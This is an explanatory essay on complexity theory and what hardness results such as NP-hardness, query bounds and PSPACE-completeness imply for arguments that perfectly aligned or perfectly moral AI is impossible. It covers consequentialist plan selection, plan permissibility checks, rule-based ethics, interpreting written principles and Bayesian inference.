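# What computational complexity implies for the limits of aligning AI

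## Complexity theory needed to judge the arguments

AI alignment means getting an AI system to act as its designers, its users or society would want. People disagree about whose wishes count and in what form, so any claim that a system is aligned assumes a standard, called the alignment target. The target might be a moral theory such as utilitarianism, a group's combined preferences, or a list of rules. Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory or communication it takes to solve a problem. Several authors have used its theorems to argue that perfect alignment is impossible for any AI, however capable.

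The arguments share a general form. A fully aligned AI would do what its target prescribes in every situation. Working out what the target prescribes is intractable, meaning that as situations grow, the computation soon exceeds the capacity of any machine anyone could build. An AI is a program running on a machine, so it has the same limit. Therefore, no AI can be fully aligned.

The conclusion follows from the premises, at least if "fully" is read strictly. On that reading, though, a system that went wrong in one contrived situation out of a billion would fall short, as would one that went wrong daily. The argument also applies to human brains, since they are physical too. Some cognitive scientists reason in the opposite direction, that morality must be tractable because people do make moral judgements. The strength of each version of the argument depends on what "intractable" means in it,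 and complexity theorists have several notions of difficulty that are easy to confuse.

### Problems, algorithms and running time

In complexity theory, a problem is a set of questions together with a rule for which answers are right. Sorting names alphabetically is a problem, and each possible list of names is one question in it. An algorithm is one procedure for answering all of these questions, such as swapping neighbouring names until none are out of order. A slow algorithm shows little about how hard the problem is, because a faster one may exist. Swapping neighbours can take about n^2 steps to sort n names, while better methods need only about n × log n.

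Proving that a problem is hard requires ruling out every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in the Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that this would include proving that every possible setting of a neural network's weights fails. Greater intelligence alone therefore cannot overcome a hardness theorem, because a more intelligent AI is still an algorithm and the theorem already covers it.

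Theorists count an algorithm's steps as a function of input size n, the number of symbols needed to write the input down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its step count stays below a fixed power of n, such as n^2, and P is the class of problems that have such an algorithm. Finding the shortest route between two towns on a road map is in P. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n^2 steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A machine a thousand times faster would let the second algorithm handle inputs only about ten symbols longer in the same time.

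"Tractable" usually means "in P". This definition is partly a convention, since an algorithm that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time but is useless in practice. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson attributes the choice to mathematical convenience and tradition, and adds that other choices would have led to questions just as hard, for essentially the same reasons.

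### NP, reductions and the classes beyond

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Fortnow's example is a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group that computer scientists call a clique. Given 300 names, checking takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Nobody knows a method for finding the names that is much faster than trying all groups of 300. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that solutions that are quick to check are always quick to find.

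A reduction is a fast translation of one problem's inputs into another's that keeps the answers the same. One example starts with map colouring, the problem of deciding whether three colours can fill a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Artificial Intelligence, Constraint Satisfaction, and Database Problems*, Gottlob and Szeider translate this into constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing values for variables under restrictions. Each country becomes a variable, and each border becomes a constraint that permits only the six pairs of different colours. A fast program for constraint satisfaction would therefore also solve map colouring fast.

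Map colouring is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and the translation from map colouring to constraint satisfaction shows that constraint satisfaction is NP-hard too. Showing that a moral problem is hard likewise requires translating a known hard problem into it. Translating the moral problem into a hard one doesn't show this, because easy problems can also be translated into hard ones. Problems that are both NP-hard and in NP are called NP-complete. Fortnow puts their number in the tens of thousands. Each can be translated into any other, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all.

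coNP is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" answer, rather than every "yes" answer, has a proof that can be checked quickly. One example is the problem of deciding whether a controller keeps a reactor cool on every possible 100-bit sensor reading. A single reading on which the controller fails is a counterexample that proves the answer is "no", but proving a "yes" seems to require checking all 2^100 readings. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, and if P ≠ NP, none of them has a polynomial-time algorithm.

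PSPACE is the class of problems a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. An example is deciding whether the player to move can force a win in a board game such as Hex, where a winning plan has to work against every possible sequence of replies. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, so a proof that a problem is PSPACE-hard is slightly stronger evidence that it is intractable than a proof that it is NP-hard. Even if P equalled NP, a PSPACE-hard problem would lie outside P as long as PSPACE is larger than P.

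No algorithm can solve an undecidable problem for every input, even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His proof does not depend on any unproven conjecture. The problem becomes decidable if the number of steps is limited, however, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps.

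### When only one part of the input makes a problem hard

Running time can depend on more than the input size n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × n^c, where f may grow very fast but the exponent c does not change with k. Large inputs stay manageable as long as k is small.

Vertex Cover is the standard example. It asks whether a network of nodes and links has a set of at most k nodes that touches every link, such as k cameras placed at the junctions of a building so that every corridor has a camera at one end or the other. The problem is NP-complete. With 1,000 nodes and a cover of 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 candidate sets, far too many to try. A faster method starts with any link that the cover does not yet touch. One of its two ends must belong to the cover, so the method tries each end in turn, and for each it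 repeats the process with another untouched link. The cover is full after ten choices, so there are at most 2^10 = 1,024 sequences of choices. At roughly 1,000 steps per sequence, the whole search takes about a million steps.

The fastest algorithm that Gottlob and Szeider list takes on the order of 1.273^k + nk steps, or about 10,000 in this example. Even at k = 100, where 2^k steps would be infeasible, 1.273^k is only about 3 × 10^10.

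Finding a clique of 10 among 1,000 nodes can be reduced to vertex cover, but the fast method for small covers doesn't help. The reduction swaps links and non-links throughout the network, so a 10-node clique becomes the set of nodes left out of a 990-node vertex cover, and the parameter grows from 10 to 990. Clique is complete for a class named W[1], which theorists take as strong evidence that it has no algorithm of the form f(k) × n^c.

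The difficulty of constraint satisfaction depends on which parameters are small. If only the number of possible values is small, the problem remains NP-hard, since colouring a map with just three colours is already NP-hard. If only the number of variables is small, the problem is W[1]-complete. If both are small, a program can try every combination.

### Limits on information

NP-hardness results are conditional. Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that the field lacks the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds on computing time, so it relies on assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

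Bounds on information need no such assumption. Suppose a prize is in one of a million closed boxes. In the worst case, a searcher must open 999,999 of them to know where it is. This is a query bound, and a faster computer does not help because the searcher lacks information. Communication complexity sets similar bounds on messages. If two people each hold a million-bit file and want to be certain that the files are identical, they must exchange about a million bits in the worst case. There are also bounds on sampling. A pollster who wants to estimate a percentage to within one point, with 95 per cent confidence, needs nearly 10,000 respondents, and halving the error takes four times as many.

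Limits on samples apply directly to how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict which output they would prefer. Developers then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The comparisons are a sample of human judgement, so a bound on samples applies no matter how much computing power the developer has.

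These bounds would hold even if P = NP, but they depend on assumptions about which questions are allowed, what the parties know beforehand and how much error they will accept. If the boxes held numbers in ascending order, searching for one number would mean opening only about twenty boxes. The two file-holders can compare short random fingerprints of their files, exchanging fewer than a hundred bits, if they accept a chance of error below one in ten thousand.

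### Where P versus NP stands

Fortnow (2009) remarked in *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* that the survey could consist of two words, "Still open." The problem is still open in December 2026, although AI-written proofs have changed a good deal of the research around it.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows slightly more slowly than n. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That covers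 anything that fits in a computer's memory, so the algorithm has no practical effect.

The effect on theory is larger. Researchers had derived many lower bounds from the hypothesis, and those bounds have lost that support, though Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they may still be true. Theorems that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the permanent is still the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computing the determinant takes only polynomially many additions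 and multiplications. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that, by Anthropic's proof, the permanent of an n-by-n table requires at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c above zero, which eventually exceeds every polynomial.

The proof covers only computations built from addition and multiplication, so it does not settle P versus NP. An ordinary program can also read the individual digits of a number and use them to choose its next step. Fortnow gives an example of how much the two settings may differ. Deciding whether a two-layer logical circuit can ever output "true" is NP-complete, but deciding whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero is easy with the help of random numbers.

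Belief in P ≠ NP therefore still rests on indirect evidence. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two main reasons for it. Many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for satisfiability, and such an algorithm would also give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. The post gives more weight to the second reason, which seems right, since long failure to find a better algorithm was also evidence for the exponential-time hypothesis. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent when that hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96 after the VP ≠ VNP result. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof, whether by people or machines, and Aaronson declines to guess whether one is a day or a year away.

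### Worst cases and ordinary ones

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but NP-hardness doesn't determine how often those inputs arise in practice. The inputs a reduction produces can be very odd. For example, a proof that some moral problem is NP-hard might rely on dilemmas in which every person and consequence represents a country on a map.

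Large practical instances are often solvable because they have structure that a program can exploit. Modern satisfiability solvers guess values and work out the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they record a new clause that rules out the combination responsible, so the search never repeats it. Other instances have a small hidden parameter, such as treewidth, which measures how closely a network resembles a tree. Gottlob and Szeider report a general belief that treewidth is low in many practical problems. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that OpenAI's new algorithm will never beat the existing solvers, and asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

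Code-breaking is an important exception. Cryptographers choose their instances so that typical ones are hard. Success on everyday inputs therefore doesn't guarantee success on inputs that someone has chosen carefully. An AI system whose users try to make it misbehave faces such inputs at least some of the time.

How much a hardness theorem counts against a proposed alignment target depends on four questions.

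1. What exactly is hard? Finding the best action, checking that a given action is permissible and getting several parties to agree are separate problems, and a theorem about one need not carry over to another.
2. On what assumption? An NP-hardness result needs P ≠ NP before it implies intractability, a query bound needs a restriction on the questions, and a bound derived from the exponential-time hypothesis now needs a new proof.
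3. In which parameter does the difficulty grow? It may be the number of people, of rules or of steps in a plan, and in real decisions that number may be small.
4. Does approximation help? For Vertex Cover, taking both ends of each untouched link gives a cover at most twice the smallest size, and the proof of the unique games conjecture, which Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported in October, makes any better constant factor NP-hard to guarantee.

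## Finding the right action under a moral theory

Consequentialist moral theories hold that only an act's outcomes make it right or wrong. The best known is utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. An AI system with utilitarianism as its alignment target would have to find that act. This can be hard even if the system knows exactly what each option would lead to, because it can combine options, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of options.

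Carson Reynolds analysed how much computation it takes to evaluate actions in 2005. According to *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius), Reynolds found that consequentialism and deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by rules and duties, both take exponential time in the worst case. Miles Brundage discussed the computational limits of ethical machines more informally in 2014. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) makes the argument in much more detail and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

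### Choosing a plan when outcomes are known

Stenseke begins by setting uncertainty aside and giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the moral value of any act or plan in one step. In the simplest problem, C1, the agent must choose the best of n acts. A program can query the oracle about each act in turn and store the best so far. This takes 3 + 5n instructions by Stenseke's count, so the time grows linearly with n. In C2, each act has several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, which add up to a total. With i values per act, the program makes n × i queries, which is still polynomial.

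C3 allows plans of up to two acts. Two acts together may do more or less good than the sum of what each does alone. In Stenseke's example, sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are both tasty but make a bad salad. The program therefore has to query every pair as well as every single act, which takes n(n+1)/2 queries, or n^2 if order matters.

C4 removes the limit on length. There are 2^n − 1 ways to choose one or more of n acts. If order matters, there are e × n! − 1 plans, rounded down, where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

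| Acts available | Plans of one act | Up to two acts | Up to two, in order | Any length | Any length, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10^18 |

At a billion questions a second, the last entry would take about 200 years. With four acts, even the longest list has only 64 plans. The difficulty therefore grows with the number of acts the agent may combine. If a plan can contain at most k acts, there are roughly n^k plans, which is polynomial in n for any fixed k. But the exponent rises with k, so trying every plan is not fixed-parameter tractable.

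### What makes long plans hard

Stenseke attributes the computational difficulty of finding the best combination partly to the assumption that P ≠ NP. Whether that assumption matters depends on how the agent learns the value of each combination.

If the oracle is the only source of information and the values can be anything, a query bound applies, as it did for the closed boxes. Any plan the agent hasn't asked about could still be the best, so it must ask all 2^n − 1 questions to be sure of finding the best plan, even if P = NP. Settling for a good plan doesn't help much. Asking about 300 random plans gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one in the top 1 per cent, but if only one plan prevents a disaster and the others achieve nothing, a plan in the top 1 per cent is probably worthless.

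Moral values are unlikely to be this arbitrary. A table that gave an arbitrary value to every combination of 100 acts would have about 10^30 entries. Finding the largest entry in a table supplied as input would count as easy, because the time needed is proportional to the length of the input. A problem of this kind can be NP-hard only if a short description determines the values of a very large number of plans.

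One such description lists the value of each act and the effect of each pair. For 100 acts, that is only 5,050 numbers. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has studied this problem under the name "subset choice". Suppose a doctor can prescribe any combination of four drugs. Taken alone, drug A does 5 units of good, B does 4, C does 4 and D does 3. Taking A with B causes a reaction that subtracts 8 units from the total, and taking A with C subtracts 3, while C and D reinforce each other and add 2.

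Prescribing all four drugs scores 16 − 8 − 3 + 2 = 7. A doctor who keeps adding whichever drug helps most would start with A, add D for 3 more units, then add C for another 3, and stop at 11, because adding B or dropping any of the three would lower the score. Yet the best prescription is B, C and D, which scores 13 and leaves out A, the drug that is best on its own.

This step-by-step method can do far worse than 11 out of 13. Suppose one drug is worth 2 units, a hundred others are worth 1 each, and combining the first drug with any of the others subtracts 2 units. The doctor picks the first drug and stops with a score of 2, although the other hundred together would have scored 100.

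Subset choice is NP-hard because the clique problem, which asks for the largest group of mutual friends among Facebook users, can be translated into it. Each user becomes an act that adds 1 unit to a plan's score, and any two users who are not friends become a pair of acts that together subtract 2 units. If a plan contains such a pair, dropping one of the two acts loses 1 unit but removes a penalty of at least 2. The best plan therefore contains only mutual friends, and its score is the size of the largest clique. Approximating the best plan is also hard in general, because it is NP-hard to get within even a factor of n^0.99 of the largest clique among n users, and the translation carries this result over to plans.

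Restricting the interactions helps much more. If every interaction is positive, a program can find the best plan in polynomial time, even when some acts do harm on their own. The problem is also easy when the network of interactions has low treewidth, as it does for the four drugs. Their interactions form a chain, B–A–C–D. A program can work along the chain and keep two totals at each drug, the best score so far without that drug and the best score with it. After B the totals are 0 and 4, after A they are 4 and 5, after C they are 5 and 8, and after D they are 8 and 13. The time this takes is proportional to the number of drugs.

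If no drugs interact, the doctor only needs to prescribe every drug with a positive value. If the drugs also have prices and the budget is limited, the choice becomes the knapsack problem. This is also NP-hard, but polynomial-time algorithms can get within 1 per cent of the best score. So C4 alone doesn't show that real moral choices are intractable. Whether they are depends on how many of the available acts interact, and in what pattern.

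### Judging a plan that someone has already made

An agent that already has a plan may only need to know whether the plan is permissible. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) defines several moral principles precisely enough for a program to apply them. In the paper's model, a situation is a list of facts, which actions and outside events can change. Each fact and action has a number that represents how good or bad it is.

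They tried their definitions on the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. Each survivor counts as +1 and each death as −1, so pulling the lever gives a total of 4 and doing nothing gives −4. In a second version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. The totals are the same, but pushing him has a value of −1 in itself, while pulling a lever has a value of 0.

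Under their utilitarian principle, a plan is permissible if the agent could not have reached a state with a higher total, so both pulling and pushing are permissible. Under their deontological principle, a plan is permissible if none of its actions has a negative value, so only pulling is permissible. Under their "do no harm" principle, a plan is impermissible if leaving out some of its actions would have prevented a harm that exists at the end. Both plans are impermissible under this principle because the one man would otherwise have lived.

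According to Stenseke, the same three authors showed in a 2020 journal article that making such judgements takes linear time under act deontology, is coNP-complete under harm-avoidance principles, and is PSPACE-complete under utilitarianism.

For deontology, a program reads through the plan once and looks up the number attached to each action.

For harm avoidance, there are 2^n ways to leave actions out of a plan of n actions. If one of them would have prevented the harm, a program can confirm this quickly by running the shortened plan, which puts the problem in coNP. A water supply example shows why the problem is also coNP-hard. The water is already contaminated, and the plan opens a series of valves one at a time and then flushes the pipes. Flushing clears the contamination only if the valve settings satisfy a given 3-SAT formula, which is false when every valve is open, so the full plan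 leaves the water contaminated. Leaving out some of the valve actions would keep those valves closed. Deciding whether this could have cleared the water means deciding whether any setting satisfies the formula.

For utilitarianism, the program must compare the plan's end state with every state that any other plan could have reached. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow about a billion states. A better state counts against the plan only if the agent can reach it, and reaching it might take a billion steps, as with a lock whose 30 switches have to run through every setting in order. Deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. It can be turned into the utilitarian problem by making the goal the only fact with any value, because doing nothing is then permissible exactly when the goal can't be reached.

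Much of this last difficulty comes from plans too long for anyone to carry out. If only plans of polynomial length count as alternatives, any better plan is a short counterexample to the claim that the chosen plan is best, so the utilitarian judgement drops from PSPACE to coNP.

The linear time for deontology is only the time to check a plan. Finding a permissible plan that achieves some goal is still PSPACE-complete, because it is a planning problem with the forbidden actions removed. Checking is fast because someone has already decided that pushing a man off a bridge is worth −1 and put this number into the input. The time deontology takes can easily differ between two models if one of them supplies the moral labels in advance, so the linear result need not conflict with Reynolds's exponential one, although Stenseke and Balkenius describe them as conflicting.

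### Whether rules are cheaper to follow

A program can carry out the rule "if X, do Y" in a single step, but this finds the right action only if Y is right whenever X holds and the program can recognise X. Many people who design ethical machines assume both conditions when they expect rules to need little computation. A table with a separate entry for each possible situation would guarantee the first condition, but with 100 yes-or-no facts it would need 2^100 entries. A short rule avoids the table by covering many situations at once, but someone then has to work out which ones.

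Stenseke and Balkenius measured the saving in a simulation of ten situations, in which each possible action had a consequence worth between −40 and +40. Two programs tried every action in each situation. When a situation came up again, one program compared all its recorded results, while the other followed a stored rule giving the best action. Both settled on the best actions, but the program with rules used a twentieth of the resources. This saving depended on having already tried every action and on the same ten situations recurring unchanged.

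The Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would like to be treated, seems to need no such preparation. Stenseke distinguishes three versions of it. In the simplest, an agent checks each of n actions against its own p preferences, which takes n × p steps. On this version, a judge who doesn't want to go to prison should never send anyone there. The second version uses the preferences of everyone affected, so with o other people it takes n × p × o steps. For 10 actions, 20 preferences each and 8 billion people, that is 1.6 trillion checks, which would take less than half an hour on a computer that makes a billion checks a second. Learning the 160 billion preferences would be much harder than processing them.

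In the third version, agents apply the Golden Rule as they would want others to apply it to them. Stenseke doesn't give a running time for this version, because the time depends on what agents expect of one another and on their abilities in general.

Rule utilitarians look for rules that would have the best results if people generally followed them. Game theorists can model such a rule as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, and Stenseke reports that finding one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. If the players can respond to a shared signal, such as a traffic light, finding the best equilibrium takes polynomial time, provided that the input lists the payoff of every combination of choices. That list grows exponentially with the number of players, and for most kinds of game with a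 shorter description, the problem is NP-hard again.

A machine might also have to reason about its rules, for example to check whether two of them conflict. Deontic logic is a formal language for this, with symbols for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that". In the standard version, something is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable possible world. Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that testing whether a formula is valid, meaning true in every possible arrangement of worlds, is PSPACE-complete for several logics of this type. The difficulty comes from nested rules. A rule about what people ought to permit concerns worlds that are acceptable relative to other worlds, and the resulting tree of worlds can be exponentially large. A program needs only polynomial memory because it can explore the tree one branch at a time.

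Reasoning in more expressive logical languages takes more computation. Stenseke notes that testing whether a formula can be true is EXPTIME-complete in propositional dynamic logic, which can describe the effects of programs. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem, whether or not P equals NP. The same problem is undecidable for one fragment of a logic of agency built around the phrase "seeing to it that".

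Reasoning about rules can take less computation when they are written in a simpler language. In 2013, Guido Governatori and colleagues designed a deontic logic in which rules can override one another but contain only simple statements and their negations. A program can work out what such rules imply in polynomial time. Even in standard modal logic, checking a formula against one fully described situation takes linear time. Checking it against all possible situations takes much more computation, but a rule-follower dealing with one case at a time may never need to do that.

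### Checking conduct against written principles

Some developers use a written list of principles to align language models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such a list, and the results become training data. Young (2026) argues in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* that a system cannot fully verify that it has interpreted its principles correctly, because the task is NP-complete.

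Young's theorem concerns a narrower problem. Given a list of ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each, and constraints on which meanings can go together, the problem is to decide whether any choice of meanings satisfies all of the constraints. Young proves it NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into it. Each variable becomes a term, its two truth values become the term's two meanings, and each three-part clause becomes a constraint. The problem is in NP because a program can check any one choice of meanings in linear time.

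Young's illustration has three principles, each with two possible meanings. "Be helpful" could mean doing what users request or serving their best interests. "Be honest" could mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Protect privacy" could mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. If "be helpful" means doing what users request, "protect privacy" cannot mean not recording conversations, because the system needs the history. If "be honest" means correcting misconceptions, "be helpful" must mean serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

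Each of these constraints links only two terms, and a program can solve any problem of that form in linear time. The hardness proof needs constraints that each link three terms. It also needs many ambiguous terms, because 20 of them allow only about a million combinations, and a program can try them all. Young suggests another easy case, in which the constraints resemble Horn clauses. These have the form "if this and this, then that", so a program can start from the known facts and derive the consequences one at a time.

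The theorem concerns whether the principles have a consistent interpretation, not whether a particular answer complies with them once their meanings are fixed. Young compares a Constitutional AI instruction to look for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" to a clause with seven parts, which would be the hard kind. But an answer complies only if it avoids all seven faults, and a program can check for them one at a time. The difficulty of each check depends on the principle. Deciding whether an answer is harmful may involve predicting its consequences, which raises the problems of consequentialism again.

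Young also proposes that a system that responds quickly to complicated principles cannot be fully checking its interpretation of them. This holds at most for a system that starts afresh with every question. A developer could search for a consistent interpretation once, over several weeks if necessary, and the system could then reuse the result for every answer.

Finding a consistent interpretation may not be enough for safety, because there can be several. The five consistent interpretations in Young's example differ on all three principles. Young conjectures that deciding whether consistent interpretations exist and agree on the terms that matter for safety is even harder, and recommends that a system stop and ask a person when the interpretations differ on those terms.

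### The claim that perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke bases the impossibility claim on the combinatorics of plans and on hardness results for rules, logic, prediction, games and learning. As stated, the claim assumes that P ≠ NP is true and that the extended Church–Turing thesis is "false". The word "false" must be a slip, because the argument needs the thesis to be true. According to the thesis, an ordinary computer can simulate any machine that anyone could build, with at most a polynomial slowdown. If it were false, some unusual machine might solve NP-hard problems quickly.

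Stenseke's argument needs only a somewhat weaker assumption than the thesis, namely that no machine anyone could build solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Quantum computers may be an exception to the thesis, but most theorists don't expect them to solve NP-hard problems that fast. When the agent can only query an oracle, a quantum computer still needs on the order of 2^(n/2) queries, which is about 10^15 for 100 acts.

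A second weakness is that Stenseke concentrates on exact ("perfect") solutions, partly because the theories, read strictly, prescribe them, and partly because anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how close is close enough. Some consequentialists hold that an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough, but whether this makes the problem easier depends on the threshold. In the version with pairwise interactions, deciding whether any plan scores at least k is NP-hard, because it includes deciding whether there is a clique of size k. If "good enough" only means better than doing nothing, a single act with a positive value is enough.

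On the strict reading, the conclusion is correct if the assumptions about computing hold and the machine must handle subset choice with any number of acts and any pattern of interactions. No such machine can always find the best plan in a reasonable time, though a machine that only ever chooses among four drugs can.

### Standards of rightness and decision procedures

Utilitarians had an answer to this kind of objection before anyone stated it in terms of complexity. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales distinguished what makes an act right from how a person should decide what to do. Utilitarianism may be a correct account of the first without being a usable method for the second. Similarly, the best move in chess is the one that leads to the best result against perfect play, even though players choose their moves by other means. In 1984 Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist",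 who is committed to leading a life with good outcomes and for that reason often acts out of affection or habit without calculating.

This reply works as a defence of the theory, because an intractable standard can still be true and useful. In the drug example, the prescription that scores 11 is better by the standard than the one that scores 7, even if the doctor never finds the one that scores 13. A developer could compare two AI systems in the same way.

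Railton's agent must still get some cases wrong, assuming P ≠ NP. Habits and rules of thumb are also algorithms when a computer runs them, so no set of them can be both fast and right in every case.

Critics of the distinction argue that "ought" implies "can", so if no agent can find the best act, it cannot be true that agents ought to perform it. Frances Howard-Snyder argued similarly in 1997, also using chess. A novice can make each of the moves that would defeat a champion, but it would be odd to say that the novice can defeat the champion. Stenseke likewise proposes that a theory meant to guide action should set only problems that its followers have the resources to solve (see the section on human minds).

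The defender could reply that "can" has two meanings. A doctor with 100 drugs to choose from can write the best prescription, since nothing prevents it, but has no reliable way to identify it. If "ought" requires only the ability to write the prescription, the standard is unchanged. If it requires the ability to identify the prescription, the doctor's duty is reduced to something like choosing the best one that a reasonable search would find.

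Even on the second meaning, hardness theorems give an agent less of an excuse for failing than they seem to. They apply to problems with unlimited numbers of cases. If P ≠ NP, they rule out a single fast program that is right in every case, but for any one case there is a short program that prints the right answer. The theorems can therefore show that an agent could not have been right every time, but not that it was unable to find the right act on the occasion when it failed.

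## Predicting outcomes and acting under uncertainty

So far the agent has had an oracle that returned the value of any plan, which meant it never had to predict anything. Real agents are usually unsure what their actions will lead to. The standard advice is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the option with the highest total. If a treatment has a 70 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30 per cent chance of doing 5 units of harm, its expected utility is 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, which makes it slightly better than a treatment that is certain to do 5 units of good.

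An agent that follows this advice must compute the probabilities of outcomes, given what it knows. It must then compute a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, such as "test the patient first, and give the drug only if the test is negative".

### Why exact prediction is hard

An agent that tracks 30 yes-or-no facts would need to store about a billion probabilities to have one for every combination. A Bayesian network is a much shorter description. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes. Following the arrows never leads back to the same node. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. For example, "fever" might have "flu" and "infected wound" as parents, so its table would have four rows. Multiplying the matching entries,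 one from each table, gives the probability of a complete combination. If no node has more than three parents, the 30 tables have at most 240 rows in total.

Inference means computing the probability of one variable from the observed values of others, called the evidence. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a Bayesian network can encode a logical formula.

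The formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)" can be written as a Bayesian network. The variables x, y and z become nodes without parents, each true with probability 1/2. A fourth node, with parents x and y, represents "x or y". Its table gives probability 1 if at least one parent is true and 0 otherwise. A fifth node represents "not x or z" in the same way, and an output node is true if the fourth and fifth both are. The formula is true if x and z are both true, whatever y is, or if x is false and y is true, whatever z is. That makes four of the eight equally likely combinations, so the output is true with probability 4/8.

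With n variables, the probability that the formula is true is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. This probability is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast program for inference would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The network stays small because a chain of "and" nodes with two parents each can join any number of clauses.

Even deciding whether an outcome is possible is therefore NP-hard. Finding its exact probability requires counting all satisfying assignments, which theorists believe is much harder than finding one.

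### Whether approximation helps

Agents seldom need exact probabilities, and some estimates are easy to get. If there is no evidence, a program can simulate the network by tossing the coins at the top and working down through the tables. As with the opinion poll, about 10,000 runs are usually enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point, however large the network is.

An error of one percentage point may be too large when outcomes are rare. If an action has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, 10,000 runs will probably include no disasters, giving an estimate of zero that is still within one percentage point of the truth. An agent that cares about such risks needs a relative guarantee, such as an estimate within a factor of two of the true probability. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no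 polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within any factor unless P = NP, because it would have to distinguish zero from the smallest positive probability.

Even the weaker guarantee is hard to achieve when the probability is conditioned on evidence. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard. Always guessing 50 per cent guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

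For example, an alarm might have two triggers, with a fair coin deciding which is active. On heads, the alarm sounds if n random true-or-false values satisfy a given formula. On tails, it sounds only if n + 10 further coins all land heads. An agent hears the alarm and wants to know the probability that the first coin landed heads. That probability is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 1,024/1,025 if it is satisfiable. Even an estimate that is off by 0.49 would therefore reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

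Simulation fails here because the alarm almost never sounds, and the program has to discard every run in which it doesn't. Simulation would work if the evidence were more common. For example, if the alarm sounded in 1 per cent of runs, a million runs would leave about 10,000 to count.

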